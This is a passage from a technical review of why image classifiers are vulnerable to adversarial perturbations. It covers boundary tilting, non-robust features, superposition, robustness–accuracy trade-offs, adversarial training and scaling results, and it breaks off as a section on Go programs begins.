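Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose that the first coordinate is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and that the second coordinate is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, unrelated to the class. A classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate is always right, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from every point. Now let the classifier use the sign of

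first coordinate + 100 × second coordinate.

The added term has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it would have to be ten standard deviations from its mean to change an answer. The error rate is below 10⁻²³, so no test would detect the difference. But the boundary has turned by more than 89 degrees and now runs almost along the line the data lie on, so a typical point is only 0.01 from it. An attacker can cross the boundary by changing the second coordinate by 0.01, ten times its usual variation, while barely changing the first.

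Tanay and Griffin derived a formula for how many answers change when a boundary tilts through data with a Gaussian distribution. If the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance in the other direction, turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the answers. The same turn cuts each point's distance to the boundary to less than a sixth of what it was.

One experiment tested whether training tilts boundaries, using support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that look for a wide gap between the classes. The experiment varied regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier fits its training examples. Tilt was the angle between the classifier's boundary and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. For images of 3s and 7s, the angle grew from about 4 degrees with strong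 regularisation to about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. As regularisation weakened further, the classifier made fewer training errors but more test errors, and its boundary tilted along directions in which the images vary little. The changes needed to fool it also became smaller and looked more like noise.

Tanay and Griffin got the same result on the black-and-white task once they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below an error rate of 2.5%. A regularised classifier turned by 3 degrees and remained robust. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted all the noise images, turned by 87 degrees, and became vulnerable to barely perceptible changes.

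They built their most extreme classifier by rescaling the data so that every direction had the same variance, which magnified directions in which the digits hardly differ. It had a test error of 1.5% on ordinary digits, but changes of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ reversed its answers. With mistakes that close to the data, random disturbances would fool it too, which doesn't usually happen with image networks.

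Tanay and Griffin suspected that something similar happens in deep networks, because the changes that fool them also look like noise. They did not test this, and they did not know how to regularise a deep network to prevent it. Their penalty worked on pixel values but not when they applied it after the rescaling. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a different weight penalty on a network's first layer. Even a small penalty stopped the network from fitting its training digits, and smaller ones brought no benefit.

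Tilting also can't be the only cause. On the concentric spheres, the data vary equally in all directions, so a boundary has no low-variance direction to tilt along.

### Networks with random weights

Networks may be fragile before they learn anything. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied two-class convolutional networks with random Gaussian weights. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They proved that, for any fixed input with values between -1 and 1, a single step along the gradient changes the network's answer with probability at least 95%. The length of this step does not grow with the number of input values.

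If most of the input values are not close to zero, the length of the input grows in proportion to √N, so the step is on the order of 1/√N of that length. For a photograph with 150,528 values, 1/√N is about 0.26%, but this must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not determine.

The proof, in a slightly simplified form, combines three facts that hold with high probability:

1. The network's output at the input is no larger than some constant a.
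2. The output has a slope of at least C in its steepest direction.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so the slope stays at or above 2C/3.

Moving a distance of 2a/C in the steepest downhill direction therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output becomes negative and the answer changes.

A random linear classifier is equally fragile. In high dimensions, a random weight vector is almost perpendicular to any given image, so the image lies close to the boundary. Earlier work had proved similar results for random fully connected networks, and Daniely and Mehalel proved one for random convolutional networks. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

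An untrained network classifies no better than chance, so a changed answer isn't meaningfully a new mistake. Training also changes the quantities in the proof. It raises the output on training images, which moves the boundary away from them, but it can also raise the slope, which brings the boundary closer. The theorem does not determine which effect is stronger.

Some of the initial randomness can survive training. In a fully connected network, each training step changes the weight on a pixel in proportion to that pixel's value. If a corner pixel is blank in every training digit, its weights never receive an update, and they keep their random starting values unless a penalty shrinks them. These weights have no effect during training, but an attacker can use them by brightening the pixel. This is a simple form of boundary tilting, because the network is sensitive to a direction in which the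 training data do not vary.

### Solutions that gradient descent prefers

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to separate two classes by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights keep growing, but their proportions approach fixed values. These limiting proportions satisfy the first-order conditions for the problem of keeping the weights as small as possible while giving every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of the right class.

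For a linear classifier, solving this problem puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. For a network with hidden units, it can have the opposite effect. Vardi and colleagues give an example, shown here for images with 784 pixels. Each of the 784 training images has a different pixel set to 28 and all others set to zero. The first 392 images belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class.

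One network that solves the task has a hidden unit for each image. Each unit outputs 1 for its own image. For every other image its input is −1, so the ReLU makes its output 0. A change to an image needs a length of at least 14 to bring that image's unit to 0 or to activate any other unit, so no shorter change can alter the answer.

A second network has the same units, but with weights half as large and no constant terms. Each image still gets a score of 1 from its own unit, but the input to every other unit is exactly 0, so any increase activates it. An attacker can take a positive image and raise each of the 392 pixels that belong to negative images by 1/7. Each of the 392 negative units then outputs about 0.005, and together they contribute −2, which lowers the total score from 1 to −1. The L2 length of this change is 2.83, about a fifth of what the first network can withstand. Yet the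 second network achieves the same scores with smaller weights, so it is better by the standard that gradient flow tends towards.

The general theorem covers networks of any width that meet the first-order conditions, provided the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. A single change, built by adding the inputs of one class and subtracting those of the other, then reverses the answer on every training example. The same change works on all networks that gradient flow might reach from those data. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues found that the change also worked for much larger training sets than the theorem allows. It reversed the answers on at least 92% of the training examples, and networks with 100 and 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile.

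Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended this result from training examples to new ones. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient flow produces networks that classify new examples well, even if the networks have far more weights than training examples. They also proved that a robust network exists, which an attacker can fool only with a change longer than √d/8. But a change of the order of √(d/k) is enough to fool the networks that gradient flow produces, when each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

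Near any example, the robust network responds only to the direction of that example's own cluster, while the trained network responds to the directions of all k clusters. A linear classifier that adds up the evidence from every cluster has the same weakness. Suppose there are 100 clusters with perpendicular centres in 10,000 dimensions, half of them in each class, and each centre has length 100. Two centres of opposite classes are about 141 apart, so a good boundary could stay about 70 from both. The linear classifier's boundary is only 10 from each centre, because an attacker can add a little evidence against the right class from every cluster.

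If both classes have equally many clusters, the harmful direction is the difference between the two class averages, which is the same direction that the nearest-centroid classifier uses. Tanay and Griffin treated that classifier as the least tilted one possible, though they acknowledged that it can have adversarial examples too. The errors do not lie in directions of low variance, and they do not come from overfitting, since the networks generalise.

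The theorems apply to networks with one hidden layer, idealised training that continues indefinitely, and data much simpler than photographs. They do show that an accurate but fragile network can be the normal outcome of training even when a robust network of the same kind exists, because nothing in the training loss favours the robust one.

### Fragile patterns that carry information

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the fragile directions are useful for classification. In their account, images contain patterns that help predict the class, even in new images, but that a tiny change can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. A network trained only for accuracy has no reason to ignore them, even if people can't see them.

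The brightness difference in the line images is a small example. A classifier that uses it has learned something true about the data, even though an attacker can easily reverse the difference.

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a target class, and used an attack to change the image slightly until an existing network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a dog that the network now classified as a cat became a training example for "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these altered images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

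Suppose the attacker in this test picks a target class at random for each line image and adjusts the brightness to match it. The line's direction then has no connection with the new label, while brightness predicts it perfectly. A new classifier trained on these images would learn to use brightness and would be right on every unaltered image. If the attack had instead exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing useful about unaltered images.

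The new networks classified unaltered images far better than chance, so the attacks had added patterns that help recognise the target class in ordinary pictures. In a second version of the experiment, all images of a class were given the same wrong target, so the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new networks still did better than chance.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in a comment published the same year that some adversarial examples are just faults. He constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but did not carry over to others. When he trained a new network on images altered this way and given the wrong labels, it did not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, but answered that their thesis only required some adversarial examples to come from useful features. They added that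 these faults fit their view that other attacks carry over between networks because the networks share features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) later tested whether the fragile patterns are also useful in systems that learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns that had helped in training with labels were of little use there, while features that survive small changes remained useful. The fragile patterns may therefore be shortcuts for assigning labels and have little to do with the general structure of images.

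The experiment with wrong labels is strong evidence that ordinary attacks add information about the target class. It does not explain why a network gives that information so much weight, or why the information is stored in a form that small changes can reach. The result is also compatible with other mechanisms. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates combinations of useful parts of a network that interfere with each other. A second network trained on these attacks could also learn something about ordinary images.

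### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis base this suggestion on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with 20 dimensions has only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores 100 features, some must overlap, and activating one then slightly activates others. This causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once.

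If the 100 directions are spread evenly over the 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20, or 5. The feature's overlap with itself is 1, so the squares of the other 99 add up to 4, and a typical overlap is about 0.2 in size. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε, and who chooses the signs to match the overlaps, can make the target feature appear to change by up to about 21ε, compared with ε if there were no overlap. The contributions add up in the same way as those of the pixels in the linear explanation.

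In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this with an artificial task in which the true class can be recomputed after any change to the input. Each input contains some evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most. The network has to pass all the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. They calculated the best direction of attack from the resulting overlaps and compared it with the direction PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the directions are identical and values around 0 mean they are unrelated.

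When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Every change that altered the network's answer also altered the true class. So in this task, overlap between the classes' directions caused the fragility.

Overlap can also explain why attacks carry over between networks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs for different classes occurred together. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks carried over to another network. When the inputs were linked in pairs, 33% did. When a pattern linked all the classes, the networks arranged them almost identically, and 98% carried over.

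They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches, and checked whether the overlaps between the stored classes predicted how an attack affects classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. The network with two dimensions was also much less accurate, at 58.7% against 89.3%. Ordinary image networks usually have more dimensions than this at the output and are still fragile, so overlap between the final classes can explain only a small part of their fragility on CIFAR-10. Overlap between features in earlier layers might explain more, but those features are unknown and harder to measure.

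Even without a deliberately narrow layer, training can compress what a network stores. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, until a transformer's activations effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This casts some doubt on the idea that regularisation generally protects a network, although the correlation measures the structure of the attacks, not how often they succeed.

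Gorton and Lewis studied a small artificial network that compresses 100 features into 20 units. When they increased superposition by making features rarer, the network generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training of the same kind of network reduced superposition. One arrangement, in which pairs of features point in exactly opposite directions, was less vulnerable than expected from this trend, so vulnerability depends on more than the amount of overlap.

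In real networks, researchers could measure superposition only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet network. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders did this better for versions that adversarial training had made more robust, as expected if those versions had less superposition. However, adversarial training changes much else in a network, and some other change could also make the activations easier to rebuild.

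They also counted active features in the last stage of the network. A clean image activated about 126 on average, and an image altered by PGD about 351. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the number only to 128. One-step attacks also fool many ordinary networks, so an attack probably doesn't need to activate many extra features in the last stage to succeed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

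### Predictions that differ

Most of these accounts can be true together because they describe different parts of the same process. The data may contain patterns that are informative but weak at each pixel. Training pushes a network toward using all of them, and a narrow layer may force it to store them in overlapping directions. Because the network responds almost linearly, an attacker can then add up many small effects. The proposal that the region a network assigns to each class fills nearly all dimensions of the input space describes a possible result of this process more than a separate cause.

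The accounts do differ on where the nearby errors should lie and what should push them away.

| Account | Where nearby errors should lie | What should push them away |
|---|---|---|
| Linear response | Along the gradient, continuing well past the boundary | Units that respond only near familiar inputs |
| Boundary tilting | In directions where the data barely vary | Less overfitting, or penalties on those directions |
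| Leftover random weights | In directions absent from the training images, different for each random start | Shrinking weights that training never uses |
| Training bias | Along sums of evidence from many clusters | A different training objective for the same network |
| Fragile features | Along patterns that predict the class in ordinary images | Training that gives those patterns less weight |
| Superposition | Along combinations of overlapping features | More dimensions, or less overlap between features |

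The explanations disagree most clearly about whether the directions that fool a network carry information about the class. If a boundary leans along a direction unrelated to the class, training a new network on images altered in that direction should not help it classify ordinary pictures. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues counts against the leaning boundary as a general explanation, but Nakkiran's examples show that it can still explain some errors.

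Another way to test these explanations is to see whether attacks made for one network fool others. Leftover random weights differ from one training run to the next, so attacks based on them should fail on other networks. Attacks based on overfitting should fail on networks trained on different data, while attacks based on useful features should still work, because those features should appear in any large sample of the same kind of images. In the 2013 experiment with two halves of MNIST, small changes rarely fooled a network trained on the other half, but enlarged ones fooled it far more often than random noise did. Part of the fragility therefore seems to come from the particular training set and part from what the two halves have in common.

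The decisive test of the superposition explanation would be to reduce the overlap between features in a full-sized image network, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the nearest errors move farther from the data. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

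## Do higher accuracy, more data and larger models remove the fragility?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy drops to 0%. In April 2026, the most robust network on the list classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that network for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

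Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run the *RobustBench* leaderboard, test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower its score if someone finds a stronger attack. They also publish tables of downloadable networks. The figures below come from these tables and the leaderboard. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Images and budget | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Ordinary network, under attack | Most robust network, unaltered images | Most robust network, under attack |
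|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 94.78% | 0% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | not listed | not listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.52% | 0% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The robust networks all come from adversarial training. They are also much larger than the ordinary ones, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a network of a given size loses by becoming robust.

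Among ordinary networks, higher accuracy has not brought robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks using attacks that aimed for the class each network considered least likely. The L-infinity distance to such an error roughly followed the formula

distance = 0.043 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.085.

As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, this distance falls by about two-thirds. The formula reaches zero at an accuracy of 86%, so it can't hold for networks more accurate than that. The study suggested that more accurate networks are more sensitive to fine details, such as those that distinguish dog breeds, and that this sensitivity also helps an attacker. But the networks differed in design as well as accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy itself reduced the distance.

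### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y in 95% of examples and −y in the rest. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

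Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of this average to −0.03y, and the sign is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, and no change smaller than 1 to that feature alters its answer.

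Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task with an error rate of at most δ on ordinary examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy at most 76%.

After the attack, a positive example whose first feature is +1 has weak features with the same distribution as those of an ordinary negative example. It therefore looks just like an ordinary negative example whose first feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it is right about the attacked examples only as often as it is wrong about the ordinary ones they resemble. Only 5% of ordinary examples have a wrong first feature, but 95% of attacked examples look like them. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

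More training data can't resolve this conflict, because it affects even a classifier that makes optimal use of full knowledge of the distribution. The training objective determines whether a classifier favours accuracy or robustness. For a linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that minimising the ordinary loss gives an accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

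They also trained networks on different numbers of real images. With few training images, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered test images, especially on MNIST. As the number of images grew, the adversarially trained networks became less accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that ordinary networks use the extra data to learn weak, easily reversed patterns that adversarial training makes unusable.

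### Whether real classes are far enough apart

The proof works because a small change can make examples of one class look like examples of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* that the classes in standard image datasets are too far apart for this to happen. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart in L-infinity distance, or about 54/255, and the closest test image to a training image of another class was 0.220 away. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 can close a gap of at most 16/255 by moving both images towards each other. In MNIST, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, and the limit on pixel changes was 0.1.

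A robust classifier exists if all possible images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seen in practice comes from the training methods, not the images.

But distances between sampled images don't establish that the classes as a whole are separated. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' invented task, with the numbers used above. The L-infinity distance between two examples is the largest difference in any of their 10,001 features. Even the closest pair with opposite labels would typically be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. The classes look well separated by this measure, yet no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust.

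The distances for CIFAR-10 therefore remove one obvious obstacle to a robust classifier, but they don't prove that one exists or help anyone train it. A rule that assigns everything near a training image to that image's class is robust around those images but may misclassify new ones.

### Errors on and off the data manifold

More data could still remove some adversarial errors and leave others. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, separated errors on the data manifold, the set of images that belong to the task, from errors off it. They made images of letters by shifting, slanting, scaling and rotating characters from known fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For real images of handwritten characters, clothes and faces, they approximated it with image generators.

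An on-manifold attack can change only the settings that produce an image, such as the angle of a letter, so the result is another image that the task could have contained. An ordinary attack changes pixels freely, and its result usually falls outside the task.

As Stutz and colleagues added training examples, the test error and the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell together, but ordinary attacks remained about as successful as before. The shared decline is unsurprising, because a large enough test set would eventually include the kind of error that attacks on the manifold exploit. Better generalisation therefore makes a network more reliable on the natural variations of its task, but does not necessarily protect it against arbitrary small pixel changes.

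Even on the manifold, this protection can be weak, as the ReLU network's errors on the concentric spheres show.

### How much data robust learning needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a task for which an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more examples to learn. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on the points θ and −θ, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. In a simple version, every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1.

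To estimate θ, one can reverse the sign of every training example labeled negative and then average all the examples. A linear classifier then uses the estimate's coordinates as weights. It multiplies each coordinate of a new input by the matching weight, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the sum.

With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and only one training example, each weight is the correct +1 or −1 plus noise of standard deviation 5, so its sign is right only 58% of the time. On a new input, the score's margin for the right class still averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

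An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can reduce this lead by half the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, that reduction is about 20,000, so the attack almost always succeeds. With ten examples, much of the noise in the weights averages out, so the attacker can remove only about 7,500. The remaining lead of 2,500 is more than twice the score's new standard deviation of about 940, so robust accuracy is above 99%.

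The gap widens with dimension. If d is 160,000, about the size of a large photograph, and σ is 10, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but a robust accuracy above 99% takes about 27. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), with a small enough constant, one example is enough for high ordinary accuracy in any dimension. Every learning method needs at least on the order of

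ε²√d / log d

examples for high robust accuracy.

The number of examples needed for robust learning also depends on the data distribution. Xiong and colleagues note that it is lower when each feature takes only two values than when the features are Gaussian. This fits the earlier finding that MNIST networks can resist small changes by rounding each pixel to black or white, which doesn't work for colour photographs.

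Schmidt and colleagues took up the question because adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks became robust on nearly all their training images but on only about half of the test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks during training and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Stopping training near the peak prevents much of the decline. A network can therefore learn to resist attacks on its training images without learning to resist them on new ones. More varied training images should help.

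### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke considered training examples with slightly noisy labels. A function with about as many adjustable parameters as there are examples can fit the labels. But a function that fits them closely enough to reproduce part of the noise must change steeply somewhere, unless it has many more parameters than that.

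The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest amount by which its output can change per unit of distance. Bubeck and Sellke showed that, with p parameters and up to constants and logarithmic factors, L must be at least

√(nd/p).

The bound comes from a counting argument. If the data are concentrated, as Gaussian data are, a function with a small L is nearly constant over most of them. The probability that one such function matches random label noise is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p substantially different functions, so one of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

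For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n × d is about 154 million. With 50,000 parameters, the bound on L is about 55. Reducing the bound to about 1 takes roughly 154 million parameters, 3,072 times as many.

These numbers are only a rough guide for real images. The theorem assumes concentrated data, whereas natural images vary mainly in far fewer than d directions, so a smaller effective dimension should replace d. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth function, because ordinary training doesn't directly encourage smoothness. The result could help explain why robust networks tend to be large, but it doesn't imply that larger, ordinarily trained networks will be robust.

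### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training image with the highest loss that an attack can find within the budget. The training method then adjusts the weights to minimise

the average over images of max loss(x + δ, y), for all changes δ of size at most ε.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses a ten-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training step then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

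Extra data have made adversarial training considerably more effective. The next table compares networks of one design, WideResNet-28-10, from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

| Training | Year | Unaltered images | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial, after training on other images | 2019 | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| Adversarial, with extra unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
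| Adversarial, with 100 million generated images | 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Adversarial, with 20 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

Between the first adversarially trained network in the table and the last, the loss in ordinary accuracy shrank from 7.7 to 2.3 percentage points, while robust accuracy rose by 12 points. The training procedures also changed, so the extra images may not account for all the improvement. The comparison also makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, because the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers now have an accuracy close to 100%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 network had an accuracy of 76.52% after ordinary training and 64.02% after one form of adversarial training, which gave it a robust accuracy of 34.96%.

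Combining networks can recover much of the lost accuracy. One system on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard mixes the outputs of an accurate ordinary network and a robust one. It correctly classifies 83.08% of unaltered images and 41.80% of attacked ones, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust entry. This partly supports Yang and colleagues, because it shows that much of the accuracy usually given up for robustness doesn't have to be.

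Robustness to small pixel changes doesn't always extend to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage.

### How far scaling could go

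The CIFAR-10 record has risen more slowly in recent years. The leaderboard lists 44.04% for an influential adversarially trained network from 2018, 65.87% for a network from October 2020 and 73.71% for one that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024.

To estimate what further scaling could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights. The training sets contained between 5 million and 100 million images from seven generators of different quality. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once, which let them measure the value of an additional image without the effect of repetition.

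They fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so the formula can also estimate the results of training on unlimited images of perfect quality.

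The best way to divide extra computation between a larger model and more images depended on image quality. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times as much computation was about 3.6 times as many weights and 2.7 times as many images. With the poorest generator, it was about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as many images, because additional poor images helped less.

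Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to choose network and dataset sizes more efficiently. They matched the previous record with 20% less training computation, then set a new one by using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on 300 million generated images. But the fitted formula implies that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations. They estimated that this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years.

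That estimate extends a curve over roughly nine more powers of ten, for one family of networks and one training method. A better method could change the curve, and the same paper shows that training could already be made much more efficient. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that this method will reach 90% through more computation alone.

### When the attacked image no longer shows its class

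Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of all attacked CIFAR-10 images. The attack had changed the other 10% or so enough that the original label no longer fitted. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who judged it.

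This conflicts with the usual assumption that a perturbation of up to 8/255 is too small to change the true label, but it doesn't contradict the distances Yang and colleagues measured. Two clear pictures of different classes can be 54/255 apart while an ambiguous picture lies within 8/255 of one of them, and many 32 × 32 photographs are hard to recognise even before they are perturbed.

If roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, a network that judged them as people do would score about 90% on this test. The best network's 73.71% would then be about 16 points below human performance, though it is 26 points below a perfect score. The share of images that no longer fit their labels may also grow as networks improve, because to fool a robust network, an attack more often has to change what the picture appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and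 colleagues, which found that attacks designed against robust networks fool people more easily than attacks designed against ordinary ones.

The comparison with people is unequal, though, because the attacks used the network's gradients to find its errors, while people saw images designed to fool the network. The human figure therefore measures how often the attacks changed the apparent content of the pictures, and people might do worse against attacks designed for human vision. The two estimates of 90% could also agree partly by coincidence, because one comes from a long extrapolation and the other from a small study.

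### Larger image models and models trained with text

Adversarial training also benefits from scale on larger photographs. Wang et al. (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a model with one billion weights on about one billion images and reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet. This was 11.4 percentage points above the previous record, which matches the 59.56% that Croce and colleagues list for an earlier network with a budget of 4/255. The downloadable networks in their tables don't include the new model. Its robust accuracy against L2 and L1 attacks, which its training had not used, was also 14.2 and 12.9 points above the previous records. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.)

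Training on huge collections of ordinary images and captions has not had the same effect. Small deliberate changes still fool CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. CLIP scores a match by the cosine similarity between its representations of the picture and the text. Natural photographs typically score about 0.3 with a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues adjusted noise images step by step until they scored at least 0.6, higher than real photographs, though the images still looked like noise.

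CLIP-like models can become more robust if they are trained on attacked images. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues did this from the start of training instead of adjusting a finished model. They reported an improvement of about 20% in robustness on ImageNet over the best earlier models of this type, and further gains when they used the same approach in a system that answers questions about pictures.

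A network with higher robust accuracy on test photographs can still give confident wrong answers elsewhere in the input space. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a CIFAR-10 network with 43.21% robust accuracy confidently assigned to a class still varied in well over a thousand dimensions, and people could not recognise any of the classes in them. In a network with 60.04% robust accuracy, only the samples for dogs and horses were recognisable. Adversarial training has pushed many errors farther from natural images, but even the most robust networks remain confidently wrong about a vast range of inputs that look nothing like the data.

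## Does the same gap appear outside image classification?

Game-playing programs and language models can also perform very well on average and still fail on inputs found by searching for failures. Neither has an obvious equivalent of an imperceptible change to a photograph, so researchers have had to redefine what counts as an adversarial input. The most thorough experiments are on Go.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group that loses all its liberties comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

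KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives a probability for each possible next move. The search uses these to explore likely continuations, and researchers measure its size in visits per move. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he had a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

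### An opponent that wins without playing well

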